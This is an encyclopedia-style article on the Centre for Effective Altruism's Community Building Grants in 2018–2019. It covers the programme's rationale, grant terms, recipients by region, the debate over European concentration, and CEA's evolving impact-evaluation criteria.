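# The Centre for Effective Altruism's Community Building Grants: launch and first grant rounds, 2018–2019

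## What were the Community Building Grants, and why did CEA start them in 2018?

Community Building Grants are payments from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to people who organise local effective altruism groups. CEA launched the programme in February 2018, mainly so that people who ran groups in their spare time could do it as a job. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. CEA is a charity that supports the movement by running conferences and making grants. In 2018 it also managed Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate 10% of their income over their careers. The programme still exists, but according to the EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants*, CEA began handing grant evaluation over to EA Funds, a platform that pools donors' money, in 2026.

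A local group is a university, city or national group whose members meet in person. Groups put on talks, discussions, workshops and social evenings to introduce newcomers to effective altruism and keep existing members involved. Organisers hope that some members will go on to give more effectively or change careers. The Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN), a Rethink Charity project that also supported groups, reported that about a quarter of respondents to the 2017 EA Survey belonged to a local group.

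### Support for groups before 2018

In 2017, three organisations supported groups on a large scale, mostly with advice, materials and small sums. According to the *Local Group Support Overview*, a mid-2017 guide, CEA offered mentoring, some funding and a shared folder of resources, all through a single Local Groups Coordinator, Harri Besceli. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) provided leaflets, speakers and one or two organisers' meetups a year in the German-speaking countries. LEAN paid for websites, email addresses and Meetup.com accounts, and counted more than 200 groups and "presences" that it had started or helped to start. In *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017), CEA reported $40,000 in funding for groups.

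LEAN reported that the median group had only 10 members when the three organisations surveyed organisers in 2017. Of the 89 organisers who answered a question about succession, 30 thought their group was unlikely to continue after the current organisers left.

By the end of the year CEA was moving away from blanket support. It had begun to spend more time on the most established groups because it thought they might produce many times more value than an average group. In December it said it was looking into paying for full-time organisers.

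### Groups that already paid staff

A few groups already had paid organisers when *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (Besceli, 2018) made the programme public on 22 February. When a reader asked how many, an organiser from EA Sweden listed Sweden, Geneva, London, China and Australia, though someone from EA Australia replied that it had no employees yet. Two people in the Netherlands had organised full time, but they failed to raise enough to cover their basic living costs and returned to part-time organising so that they could earn money elsewhere.

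Members of the effective altruism community in London paid Sam Hilton to work full time from June 2016 to June 2017. EA London (2017) reported 70 events that year, with 900 different attendees, 12 Giving What We Can pledges, 6 other large changes of behaviour and about 175 smaller ones. Based on the events volunteers had run in earlier years, EA London guessed that it would have had a third of this effect without a salary. That would credit the funding with 12 large changes, 8 of them pledges. EA London put the cost at about $2,000 per pledge or equivalent, compared with roughly $1,000 at other movement-building organisations. A commenter under Besceli's announcement restated this as about half the impact per pound of Giving What We Can or the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

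Both figures in that comparison are rough. The $1,000 came from conversations with people who worked at other organisations. EA London's costs were about £19,800, including estimates for gifts in kind, or some £1,650 for each of 12 large changes. That is close to the $2,000 headline figure, but adding the £15,000 of salary that Hilton gave up by taking a low wage raises it to about £2,900. On the other hand, EA London left out pledges made at the student groups it supported, and it counted changes of career plan only if people could show they had already acted on them. It was this strict because, before the year began, it had predicted between 20 and 55 extra pledges based on surveys in which people reported drastic effects on their behaviour, and many of them could not point to clear evidence when asked.

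EA London concluded that the year gave no strong reason for or against funding full-time organisers in other cities. One reader replied that half of CEA's cost-effectiveness was a respectable result if CEA itself had enough money, and that the organiser's time mattered more than the salary.

### The argument for paying organisers

CEA spent much of early 2017 raising money for the movement, but its chief executive, Tara MacAulay, wrote in *CEA update, December 2017* (2017) that talent was now the more prominent bottleneck. The update also said that impact was plausibly "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people might account for much of the value the community created.

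Besceli applied both ideas to groups. Local groups were the only part of the movement that offered regular contact in person, which Besceli thought essential for passing on informal knowledge, keeping people motivated and bringing in newcomers. The impact of groups also appeared to be heavy-tailed, with some of the larger, older groups producing far more than the average. Until then, CEA and others had focused on starting groups or giving a little help to many. If a few groups produced most of the value and were limited by their organisers' time, paying salaries to their best organisers should bring more talented people to work on important problems.

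Besceli gave no figures for the heavy tail, but LEAN published some six days later in Richenda Herzig's *2017 LEAN impact assessment* (2018), which presented the strategic conclusions from the survey of groups. Ten of the 63 groups that answered the question accounted for slightly more than half of all the people whom organisers thought they had won over to an active commitment. Membership was even more uneven, partly because organisers counted members differently. The largest group counted its Facebook followers and reported over 1,300 members, of whom 160 had attended several events.

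LEAN accepted the pattern but disputed the inference. A funder needs to know how much an extra dollar achieves, and a group with high total output may be an expensive place to produce more. If $500 worth of staff time led a small group to produce three additional pledges worth $10,000 each, that could easily achieve more than the same effort spent on a group that already produces a hundred. Herzig claimed only that the skewed totals could not settle which groups were the better investment, not that small groups were. The report also pointed to London, which led on most measures and had employed an organiser since 2016. Attendance at its socials grew from around five people in 2014 to slightly more than 50 by the end of 2017. If paying an organiser caused some of that growth, London is evidence for funding organisers, but also that the leading groups were not bound to lead and that a funder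 might create a strong group elsewhere.

CEA had considered paying organisers before and decided against it, for three reasons that Besceli set out:

- **Community size.** A group needs a critical mass of regular attendees, and the movement had been too small to supply one in many places.
- **Opportunity cost.** The organisers best able to attract excellent people are excellent themselves, so they have the most valuable alternatives. CEA had not known enough about the value of groups to say when such a person should organise full time.
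- **Entrenchment.** Once a stable group exists, people rarely start a competitor. Paying its organisers strengthens that lock-in and may shut out a better version of the group later.

Besceli then listed five changes. The community had grown. Some groups had impressed CEA with their output. CEA better understood what made a group promising, and had come to think that groups did the most good by helping members form ambitious plans, which required strong groups more than large ones. The movement had more money but still lacked people for important work. Finally, CEA believed it could make clear to grantees that the programme was an experiment, meant partly to find out whether they should continue organising full time.

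Growth would directly address the worry about critical mass, and there was some evidence that effective altruism was growing. By CEA's figures, Giving What We Can went from 1,460 members at the start of 2016 to nearly 3,300 by December 2017. This evidence is indirect, since the number of people who have pledged is a poor guide to how many will attend a local meeting in a city like Geneva. LEAN also cautioned that nobody knew how many effective altruists there were or how fast the number was rising.

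The case on opportunity cost is more mixed. CEA's good impression of certain groups and its better understanding of how groups work are both relevant to whether an organiser's time is well spent. But Besceli published no results to support them, and CEA had admitted two months earlier that it had not yet systematically reviewed its support for groups in 2017, partly because it had changed its measure of success midway. It had replaced pledges, which EA London mostly counted, with referrals to careers coaching. The shortage of talent makes recruits more valuable, but it also makes the organiser more valuable in some other job. Hilton reported a low opportunity cost in London's case, having returned to the civil service on a promotion after the year out, but that is one person's career. Calling the grants an experiment was probably the best reply available, because a year's trial is a sensible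 way to learn something that nobody yet knows.

CEA had the weakest answer to the risk of entrenchment. It could decline to renew a grant, and framing the grants as an experiment made that easier. But the lock-in Besceli described comes from the existence of a stable group, and a group that loses its funding may well carry on and still deter competitors. Besceli also expected the pool of good organisers to improve as the movement grew, which makes the problem worse and is a reason to wait. EA London had listed a lower risk of collapse among the benefits of a paid organiser, but that stability also makes a group harder to replace. CEA might have replied that the groups it wanted to fund were already the established ones in their cities, so a salary would do little to entrench them further. Besceli did not say so, and the reply would not apply to a new group.

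### What a paid organiser can do that a volunteer cannot

The most direct challenge came from a reader who was planning to put up posters around a college and speak in lecture halls before class. The reader questioned paying anyone for this work because they could not see how a salary would significantly increase the time they spent on it.

An organiser answered that the grants were for groups trying to do more than that. Good talks, discussion meetings and long one-to-one conversations about careers all take time, and the biggest obstacle in this organiser's own group was that everyone had other things to do, "like earn money to pay the rent". According to a second reply, even the largest groups seemed to reach only a fraction of their intended audience, so more hours of work should produce more value if neither audience nor money was the limit. Paid organisers might also test approaches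 that volunteers never have time for.

London's year partly supports this. Average monthly attendance rose from about 90 to about 145 over the year, and kept rising afterwards. However, EA London found no sign that it was changing people's behaviour at an increasing rate, though it warned that its data were noisy and incomplete. Little of the paid working time went to long conversations. Events and publicity each took 22% of it, while one-to-one support, Facebook groups and interns together took 1%. The group had changed its approach by October 2017, when Morgan, Hilton and Nash (2017) planned to have two part-time staff concentrate on helping people start and lead high-impact careers. This was much closer to what CEA now wanted from groups, but nobody had yet measured whether it worked.

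Another commenter asked whether CEA would split a grant among several part-time organisers, since students might not want to interrupt their degrees for a full-time post. In Germany, splitting the grant would also save about €5,000 in tax, because one income of €35,000 would be taxed but three incomes of a third that size would not. However, the organisers would have to coordinate, and it would be difficult to find several people who each had all the skills CEA wanted. CEA replied that it was open to part-time and joint applications and had no strong preference.

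### The terms

Grants ran from $5,000 to $100,000 and lasted between three months and a year. The default for one full-time organiser was $35,000 a year for living costs, plus $10,000 for the group's general expenses. One such grant was more than the $40,000 that CEA had reported giving to groups in its review of 2017. Anyone who needed less than $5,000 could apply to CEA's existing fund for group expenses.

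CEA paid grants quarterly by default. Grantees had to submit a short report each quarter with an itemised list of spending, take part in occasional check-ins, and write a full report at the end. CEA was not their employer, and it could stop payments if they departed from the agreed terms. Besceli wanted a fairly hands-off relationship with grantees, which made it important to choose organisers whose judgement CEA trusted. As a charity, CEA could fund only work that furthered its legal objects. Applications were open for four weeks, until 21 March 2018, and successful applicants could delay their start until September.

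### The staff, and the cost to EA Grants

According to an October update from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018), Besceli led the programme and interviewed the first applicants in April and May 2018, and Kerry Vaughan, head of CEA's Individual Outreach Team, monitored the interviews. By July 2019, Besceli was part of a three-person Groups team led by Katie Glass, according to *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants* (Glass, 2019). The third member, Alex Barry, handled general support for all groups, including volunteer-run ones.

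CEA at first talked about administering the grants with LEAN. Instead, LEAN stopped supporting groups directly and passed that work to CEA. In *Local Effective Altruism Network's New Focus for 2019*, LEAN welcomed CEA's larger investment, which it had long advocated, and announced a $50,000 grant from CEA to support LEAN's move into research and technology.

Launching Community Building Grants took staff time away from EA Grants, a separate CEA programme that funded many kinds of projects by individuals. The first round of EA Grants, in 2017, drew 722 applications, of which CEA funded 22, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Effective Altruism Grants project update*. That round took around 800 hours of staff time and at its peak occupied three people almost fully. CEA had planned to open another public round in early 2018, with a budget of about £2 million for the year, and Vaughan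 had taken charge of it. In *EA Grants applications are now open* (2018), CEA explained that it lacked the staff to process the applications it expected, and had chosen to spend the time on launching Community Building Grants and a series of retreats.

In the meantime, CEA considered EA Grants applications only by referral, sending the form to people whose judgement it trusted. It agreed to 22 grants this way, worth about $850,000, with far less work than before. CEA acknowledged that referrals made it less likely to hear from people outside its networks, and that some good applicants may never have developed their projects because they did not know money was available. Public applications reopened in September 2018. Nobody worked on EA Grants full time until Nicole Ross arrived to run it that December. *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program* (Ross, 2019) described scattered records, verbal promises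 without full documentation, and at least one grantee who had waited about a year for payment.

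## Who received grants in 2018 and 2019, and how much?

CEA offered 22 Community Building Grants worth $623,000 in 2018 and made 30 worth $874,962 in 2019. Most of the money supported organisers while they worked on their groups. By one outside count, European groups received about 90% of the working time that CEA funded, and this led to a public dispute in late 2019.

### How CEA chose

In the launch announcement, Besceli said that CEA wanted exceptional organisers and groups with high potential. The test for organisers was whether CEA would be excited to "replicate these people 10x or 100x" in the community. This test came from the hiring advice of Y Combinator, an American company that funds and trains startups, and Besceli thought it suited people who would set a local community's culture. Organisers should be able to explain the considerations behind choosing a cause or a career, though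 they did not have to be researchers. They also needed good judgement, the social and practical skills to attract talented people, and an understanding of how community building can do harm. Besceli expected them to follow effective altruism's guiding principles, which include openness, integrity and a scientific mindset.

When assessing groups, Besceli cared most about how engaged the core members were and how well they understood the ideas. This was a deliberate move away from counting members or attendance, and again followed Y Combinator's emphasis on serving a company's 100 most dedicated users. A promising group had a small core of people who helped the organisers, a stable circle of committed members, and activities with clear goals. It also had a record of attracting people who made major contributions to important problems, or seemed likely to. This favoured established groups, because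 new groups had no such record.

Applicants sent a CV, a proposal and a description of their group if they had one. CEA interviewed those who passed the first stage and asked for references in borderline cases. According to the October update from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018), CEA scored each application on the applicant's skills and general ability, their understanding of and engagement with effective altruism and community building, and the group's future potential. The three scores had equal weight, so where there was a group to assess, two-thirds of the rating depended on the applicant. CEA treated the rating as a key input but did not base its decisions on it alone.

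Some people in the movement worried that too few people made these decisions. In reply to a forum post called *only a few people decide about funding for community*, Besceli estimated that 70% of the time spent on decisions so far had been his, 25% other CEA staff's and 5% outsiders'. In the latest round, he had done most of the interviews and written the recommendations. Two people at CEA then formally reviewed them, two external advisers also reviewed them, and CEA's executive director helped finalise the decisions.

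Besceli thought having a single funder was reasonable for a programme that awarded roughly $1 million a year through about 30 grants, because good decisions required specialist knowledge and having more funders might increase the risk that someone would fund a harmful project. One commenter added that a single funder for local groups was much less worrying than a single funder for all movement building would be. Another replied that the similarity of the funded groups might itself be a problem, since a sole funder could exclude valuable but less standard kinds of community building.

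### The first round

Of the 22 offers in 2018, 18 paid for organisers' time and four covered a group's expenses or a specific project. The total excludes a few applications that CEA passed to EA Grants. CEA granted significantly more than it had expected, mainly because the applicants were better than it had anticipated. It had also concluded that the risk of harmful indirect effects was smaller than it had thought, but it did not explain why.

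The table's figures come from a spreadsheet that an anonymous critic of the programme compiled from CEA's announcement. A full-time month is one organiser working full time for a month, and the critic counted every part-time organiser as half of a full-time one.

| Group | Organisers | Hours | Length in months | Full-time months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 2 | Full time | 12 | 24 |
| Cambridge | 1 | Full time | 12 | 12 |
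| Estonia | 1 | Full time | 12 | 12 |
| France | 1 | Full time | 12 | 12 |
| Norway | 2 | Full time | 6 | 12 |
| Oxford | 1 | Full time | 12 | 12 |
| Sweden | 1 | Full time | 12 | 12 |
| Spain | 1 | Full time | 6 | 6 |
| Czech Republic | 2 | Part time | 12 | 12 |
| London | 2 | Part time | 12 | 12 |
| Berlin | 2 | Part time | 6 | 6 |
| Madison | 1 | Part time | 12 | 6 |
| Poland | 2 | Part time | 6 | 6 |
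| Denmark | 2 | Part time | 3 | 3 |
| Freiburg | 1 | Part time | 6 | 3 |
| Melbourne | 1 | Part time | 6 | 3 |
| Montreal | 1 | Part time | 6 | 3 |
| Toronto | 1 | Part time | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** | | | **159** |

The other four offers went to a summer programme for mathematics students in Cambridge, the Oxford group, a group in India and a biosecurity group in the San Francisco Bay Area.

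CEA did not disclose how much each group received. Dividing the total of $623,000 by 159 full-time months gives a rough cost per full-time organiser of $3,900 a month, or $47,000 a year, close to the default grant of $45,000. This estimate is slightly too high because the total includes the four offers for expenses and projects, which the critic described as grants of less than $5,000 each. If so, those offers totalled less than $20,000, and a full-time organiser cost between $45,500 and $47,000 a year.

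The part-time organisers are a larger source of error. They account for 57 of the 159 months, and the half-time hours used for them in the spreadsheet are only an assumption. If they worked three days a week, the $47,000 figure falls to about $44,000.

### The grants of 2019

CEA announced a second round on 31 January 2019, with a deadline of 18 February and a budget cap of $150,000. It had not yet evaluated the first grants, so it wanted only highly promising applications that could not wait. But CEA made ten grants worth $463,000 in the round, about three times the cap, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, June 2019* (2019).

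CEA later told the critic privately that the $150,000 was for new grants only, and acknowledged that this was missing from the announcement. Glass listed new and renewed grants separately in July. The ten grants in the critic's spreadsheet are six new ones (two in Berlin and one each for Zurich, Yale, Stanford and a German scholarship project) and four apparent renewals (Norway, Geneva, Spain and Toronto). At the round's average cost per month, the new grants would have totaled $125,000 to $140,000, which is consistent with CEA's explanation. The range depends on whether the $463,000 included a year's renewal for Sweden, which CEA dated only to "earlier in 2019".

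The critic argued that more groups would have applied if they had known how much CEA would grant. That argument is weaker if most of the money went to renewals, because the cap would then have been about right for new applicants. Existing grantees had more reason to be confused.

On 7 October CEA announced more grants on the EA Forum, mostly renewals for groups whose first year had just ended. The grants were conditional on due diligence, the checks CEA makes before paying. The figures below are in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time organisers count as 1 FTE.

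| Recipient | Staff (FTE) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 1.9, plus a community space | 12 months |
| Oxford | 1.6 | 12 months |
| Cambridge | 1.5 | 12 months |
| Student Career Planning Project | 1 | 12 months |
| Geneva | 1 | 6 months |
| Sweden | 0.6 | 3 months |

The Student Career Planning Project had grown out of the Oxford group and had not previously held its own grant. Estonia, France, London and Madison had also received 12-month grants in 2018, but none was among the renewals announced by October. CEA did not say whether they had applied.

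In its review of the year, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) counted 30 Community Building Grants worth $874,962 in 2019. The announcements account for only 16 or 17 of these, depending on whether Sweden's earlier renewal was separate from the spring round. CEA gave no total for the October grants, but the critic estimated them at about $316,000 from the average cost of earlier rounds. With the spring grants, that makes about $779,000, leaving about $96,000 for the other 13 or 14 grants, or roughly $7,000 each. In October CEA had expected to offer between $50,000 and $100,000 in new grants before the end of the year, which could explain the remaining money but not why it was split among so many recipients.

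Joan Gass, CEA's managing director, later put the programme's 2018 spending at $688,875, about $66,000 more than the first-round offers. A $14,000 grant in December for a community space in Berkeley may account for part of the difference, but Gass did not explain the rest. At the end of 2018, CEA had told donors it had a budget of $3.7 million for EA Grants and Community Building Grants together. Gass thought it unlikely that EA Grants had spent more than $1 million in 2018, so the two programmes probably spent less than half of the $3.7 million. She said CEA had been too optimistic about how quickly it could launch new programmes.

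### The dispute over location

The critic's analysis, posted on the EA Forum in late 2019, covered three funding sources: Community Building Grants, EA Grants and the EA Meta Fund, a donor fund for projects that build the movement. The author stayed anonymous but told readers to assume that the author had been turned down by at least one of the three and might benefit from changes.

By the critic's count, European groups received 89.5% of the staff time that Community Building Grants had funded up to October 2019. Groups in Oxford, Cambridge and London alone received 24%. North America received 9.6% and Australia 0.8%, so Geneva (15.3%) and Oxford (12.2%) each received more than all the groups outside Europe combined. These shares are more reliable than the critic's figures for the other two funders, which depend on judgements about people's connections. For example, the critic counted a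 grant for an Oxford graduate to work at Harvard as part of the Oxford, Cambridge and London network. A Community Building Grant group's location is usually clear, although the spreadsheet leaves out money for rent and expenses.

The critic compared these shares with where effective altruists and their groups were. Europe had 43% of the groups in an online directory and about 44% of EA Survey respondents, assuming that 80% of those from unlisted countries were European. Gass cited a newer survey of groups in which Europe had 53%. A commenter gave figures from the published version of that survey, in which Europe had 50% of groups, 57% of highly engaged members, 62% of people who had engaged with a group and 72% of new attendees. Europe's share of the grants was well above all of these figures.

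Gass replied that CEA should not aim to match such shares exactly. Some of the strongest groups were in Europe, including those in Oxford and London, where notably many members had taken priority jobs. Most of the established national groups were also European, and national groups tended to ask for more money because they employed several people. The movement had started mainly in the United States and Britain, and many of its organisations were in London and Oxford. The critic was only partly persuaded, because the Bay Area also had an early community and many organisations, and the American east coast had many elite universities.

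The most useful evidence in Gass's reply was CEA's acceptance rate for each region:

| Region | Applications accepted |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 80% |
| Rest of Europe | 60% |
| Bay Area | 50% |
| United States outside the Bay Area | 80% |
| Rest of the world | 65–70% |

Gass did not give the number of applications, so some of these rates may be based on very few. Still, they do not suggest that CEA favoured European applicants. The critic also concluded that Europe received most of the money largely because many more Europeans applied. Besceli admitted that CEA did not have a good understanding of why they did.

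Publicity is one possible reason. The critic found that CEA had advertised the first round in one EA Forum post and one post in a Facebook group for organisers, but not in the movement's newsletter or main Facebook group. The critic also suspected many of the first grantees had attended a CEA retreat for European organisers. Gass pointed out that the retreat took place in April 2018, after applications had closed, though she accepted that the invitations might have prompted some people to apply. Besceli thought CEA's direct encouragement had led to fewer than five applications over the life of the programme.

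Personal contact seems to have mattered somewhat. Besceli had spoken to about half of the applicants before they applied, and CEA accepted 70% of those applicants and 50% of the others. Gass suggested that a conversation helped people judge whether they were a good fit. If so, people outside CEA's networks would have had less chance to make that judgment.

CEA's experience in early 2019 also suggests that outreach could change who applied. In January it held a retreat for American group leaders, which it credited with several strong grant applications. Groups outside Europe received about a fifth of the staff time funded that spring, up from 9% in the first round. Two or three grants could produce a change of that size, but the increase supports the critic's view that CEA was missing good applicants outside Europe. Gass conceded that CEA had run so many programmes that it hadn't built networks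 in more places, and had missed opportunities to support useful work as a result. She said a rising share of grants outside Europe would be one sign of progress.

Other commenters doubted that the figures showed a problem. One argued that the most dedicated and capable people move to the movement's hubs, so grants should go there too. The critic wondered whether people moved partly because the money was there. Another commenter compared grants with venture capital, where personal networks also matter, and thought that a promising community builder should be able to meet the funders. Someone replied that a local community, unlike a company, can't move closer to its funders.

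A more basic objection was that a country with many groups does not necessarily need many paid organisers. This is right, so the comparison with the number of groups cannot by itself show that CEA chose badly. CEA's defence was also inconclusive, because Gass gave no figures showing that the European groups achieved more with their grants than others would have.

### The Bay Area

CEA funded no organiser in the Bay Area in 2018, although about 10% of respondents to the EA Survey lived there. One commenter on the October 2018 update called this "really quite weird".

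Another commenter disagreed because existing organisations in the Bay Area already did much of what a paid organiser would do elsewhere. CEA had an office there and ran a conference in San Francisco, there were many shared houses, and people interested in AI safety could approach research institutes directly instead of starting a reading group. It was also possible that nobody suitable had applied, but someone who had asked roughly three people in the Bay Area said none of them knew the grants existed.

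At least one person, Sarah Spikes, had applied. She managed REACH, a community space in Berkeley, and said CEA had first rejected her application for lack of data. Besceli had wanted to consider more than membership and attendance figures, but applicants still needed evidence of success, which can be hard to gather before anyone funds the work. Spikes applied again in the autumn and received the $14,000 in December 2018, all of it for rent. REACH also received $5,000 from the EA Meta Fund and $24,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity. When Spikes listed these sums, the charity had paid out $10,000 of its grant as her salary. CEA first funded an organiser's time in the Bay Area in spring 2019, with a one-year, part-time grant at Stanford.

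## How did CEA judge whether a grant had worked?

CEA planned to judge grants mainly by how many of a group's members moved towards careers that it considered high-impact. By October 2019 it was using a looser test based on how promising individual members were and how much the group had influenced them. It postponed a programme-wide evaluation that it had expected around August 2019, and published a short summary of members' outcomes in December 2020.

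### The plan of October 2018

The Centre for Effective Altruism set out its plan in the October 2018 update, just after most of the first grants had begun. The evaluation had five goals:

1. Tell groups clearly what would count in their favour.
2. Make it easy for funders and the wider community to see whether grants had succeeded.
3. Give CEA enough evidence to decide on renewals and on the size of the programme.
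4. Avoid encouraging groups to chase the measure at the expense of doing the most good.
5. Take up as little of CEA's and the groups' time as possible.

Clear guidance and good incentives are hard to combine, because organisers who know exactly how they are scored can more easily work towards the score. To address this, CEA used a simple count and supplemented it with its own judgement.

In the first year of a grant, CEA would count the group members who applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached at least the interview stage. In later years, it would count the members who went on to work in those areas. CEA did not explain why the measure changed, but a year is a short time to discover effective altruism, choose a new career and find a job. CEA focused on careers because it thought they reflected a key source of the groups' value, and because it had a reasonable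 idea of what such outcomes were worth.

CEA called the positions that counted "accredited roles". It based them on the priority paths of 80,000 Hours and made the list somewhat broader. In 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths*, published four weeks before CEA's plan, there were ten priority paths:

- AI policy and strategy
- technical research on AI safety
- making grants in the most pressing problem areas
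- jobs at effective altruist organisations
- managing operations for groups that work on global catastrophic risks or effective altruism
- research into which global problems should come first
- research and strategy on biological risks
- specialising in China
- earning to give in quantitative trading, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate
- research on the psychology of decision-making, and putting it into practice

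CEA was still deciding which roles to accredit when it published the plan, so the first grantees started work without a final list. It began with a narrow list because it thought adding roles later would be easier than removing them.

Groups could also submit other achievements, such as influencing donations, helping another group or placing someone in a career not on the list. CEA would assess these case by case. To receive more funding, grantees also had to follow CEA's guiding principles and be good representatives of effective altruism, which meant having a positive effect on its public image and community culture.

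CEA intended to renew successful grants, possibly for more than a year if a group had done particularly well, but it did not set a threshold for success. The closest it came to a target was its vision of the movement in a few years' time, with the equivalent of 50 full-time organisers and more than 100 group members entering high-priority positions each year, or about two per organiser.

### An invented example

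The table shows how an imaginary university group's outcomes in its first year of funding would score under each measure. It assumes that CEA has accredited roles in AI policy, AI safety and biosecurity.

| Outcome (invented) | First-year count | Later-year count | Case-by-case credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students reach interviews for AI policy internships, and one gets a place | 2 | 0, unless they go on to work in the field | Not needed |
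| A student applies for a PhD in biosecurity but gets no interview | 0 | 0 | Unlikely |
| A graduate takes a permanent job in AI safety research | 0 | 1 | Possible in the first year |
| A lawyer in her forties starts donating 10% of her income | 0 | 0 | Possible |
| The organiser helps people in another city start a group | 0 | 0 | Possible |
| A public talk draws 200 people | 0 | 0 | Unlikely |
| **Total** | **2** | **1** | |

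The graduate's job is arguably the group's best result, but it adds nothing to the first-year count because it is neither an internship nor a graduate programme. Neither count depends on whether the group made a difference, so a student who had decided on AI policy before joining would score the same as one who had never heard of it until then.

### The distortions CEA expected

CEA recognised that groups might neglect valuable work that did not count in its evaluations. Organisers might steer members towards the field where they were most likely to get a position, even if they could do more good in another. Organisers might also spend less time helping other groups, or encouraging the careful thinking and considerate behaviour that would make members more useful in any role.

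The measure could also reward harmful behaviour. Organisers might press members to apply for positions that did not suit them, or use large-scale outreach that damaged the movement. CEA even worried that organisers would come to believe career changes mattered most, and stop questioning the measure when they had evidence against it.

CEA's two main safeguards were case-by-case credit and the requirement to represent effective altruism well. It also planned a mid-term review of the results groups reported, after which it might revise the criteria. Case-by-case credit gave organisers some reason to do work outside the main count, but a weaker one, because they couldn't know in advance how much credit they would get. It did nothing to stop them pressing members to apply. The first-year measure increased the incentive to do so, because an unsuitable applicant counted as soon as they reached an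 interview. Only the requirement to represent effective altruism well discouraged this pressure, and CEA would have had to find out about it to enforce the requirement.

### Did the measure favour some causes over others?

The strongest criticism under the EA Forum version of the plan came from a commenter whom CEA addressed as Michael. He referred to his earlier writing on moral inclusivity, so he was almost certainly the philosopher Michael Plant. In *The marketing gap and a plea for moral inclusivity*, Plant (2017) had asked the movement to say which problems were most important on a range of moral outlooks, without endorsing any one outlook.

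Michael read the priority paths as essentially work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), jobs at effective altruist organisations, and earning to give. Someone who went from doing nothing to working on animal welfare, global poverty, mental health or climate change would therefore not count. By his reading of the latest EA Survey, 54% of effective altruists put one of those four causes first. He thought CEA was offering groups money to accept its own answer to a question that effective altruists disagreed on, and that this could eventually split the movement. He also complained that CEA had not flagged such a divisive choice more clearly.

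CEA replied that it had never meant to accredit only the priority paths. Its initial list had included jobs at any organisation funded by GiveWell, which recommends charities, or by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. CEA now thought this was too broad, because Open Philanthropy funded so many kinds of organisation. It proposed instead to accredit anyone working at an organisation on the 80,000 Hours job board, which included global poverty and animal welfare organisations. It would still consider other jobs case by case.

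This answers much of the complaint about poverty and animals. Michael had also overstated the original problem, since someone earning to give can donate to any cause. But CEA did not mention mental health or climate change, so people working on those might still have needed case-by-case credit. The proposal also left 80,000 Hours to decide which employers counted. CEA defended this by saying that 80,000 Hours had done the best research on high-impact careers, and that a published list gave grantees more certainty than judging every case separately. These are good reasons to have a list and to consult 80,000 Hours about it, but they don't address Michael's worry about paying groups to favour one view.

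The survey figure is weaker evidence because CEA was trying to fund impact, and the fact that most effective altruists prefer certain causes does not show that careers in them do the most good. Michael anticipated this reply and argued that the plan still failed CEA's own test of representing effective altruism well. However, CEA used "representative" to mean someone who reflects well on the movement, not someone whose priorities match the average member's.

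### Older members

Another commenter, John, thought the measure assumed that most group members were young. He worried that it might put off older people with established careers, who were unlikely to switch. He also asked who had chosen the measure. CEA said it had chosen the measure itself but had given grantees a chance to comment.

CEA agreed that people willing to change careers were more likely to be young. It pointed out that accredited organisations also needed senior managers, such as chiefs of staff and chief operating officers. It hoped that case-by-case assessment would show how much people contributed without changing careers.

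The point about senior jobs applies only to the measure used in later years. In the first year, a 50-year-old who became a chief operating officer would not have counted, while a student who interviewed unsuccessfully for an internship would. CEA also didn't really address John's concern about how older members would feel in a group whose funding depended mainly on other people's careers. An organiser could get case-by-case credit for looking after older members, but this would be a less certain way to earn a renewal.

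### The criteria in October 2019

A year later, CEA announced a set of renewals and said the impact of its grants varied greatly. A reader called Siebe asked how it knew. Besceli replied that CEA mainly looked for members who had large opportunities to do good, and who had them in large part because of the group. This was a different test from the one in the plan.

CEA treated an offer of a job, internship or place to study from an organisation it thought impactful as evidence of a large opportunity. Besceli mentioned that the 80,000 Hours job board included many such offers, so the board had become a guide rather than a strict list. CEA also considered well-considered career plans and its staff's impressions of members they had met. To judge the group's influence, it looked at whether members said the group had greatly helped them or introduced them to effective altruism. It also considered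 the group's projects, the scale of its activities, and how healthy and welcoming it was.

Asking about influence corrected a serious fault in the original counts. But EA London had found that members' accounts of what changed their lives are unreliable. The new test also gave CEA much more discretion, because someone whom staff had met and liked could count in a group's favour. This might help the groups CEA already knew best.

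Besceli added that CEA had judged each group against these criteria and had not yet explicitly compared groups. Assessing groups individually was enough to decide whether a particular group deserved more money. It is weaker evidence that impact varied greatly, which CEA gave as one reason for making fewer new grants. Judging every group by the same criteria would reveal large differences, but Besceli said it was difficult to give more detail without a direct comparison.

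### The postponed evaluation

In January 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism said it was waiting for an impact evaluation of the first grants before deciding whether to expand the programme significantly. When a reader asked about the timing, CEA said it would probably be around August, when most of the year-long grants would end. That July, Glass still expected a deeper review of the programme.

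In a follow-up comment, Besceli said that CEA had done only the initial parts of the evaluation and did not intend to publish one before the end of 2020. It had prioritised raising money, assessing grants and developing the programme's strategy. Carrying out the evaluation and explaining it to outsiders were also more work than CEA had expected. Besceli said it was "a mistake for me to expect" that both would be done by August.

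The delay meant that CEA decided on the 2019 renewals without publishing evidence that outsiders could check. In its October announcement, CEA said it was "very pleased" with grantees' progress but gave no figures for what they had achieved. It stopped taking new applications in August 2020, partly to improve how it evaluated impact.

Some results appeared that December in *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020). CEA had surveyed 145 members of groups that held ten major grants in 2019. It judged that 86 of them, or 59%, had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. CEA then rated these cases by how much difference it thought the group had made:

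| Rating | Members | Share of the 145 surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 2% |
| Moderate | 19 | 13% |
| Weak | 64 | 44% |
| No significant action found | 59 | 41% |

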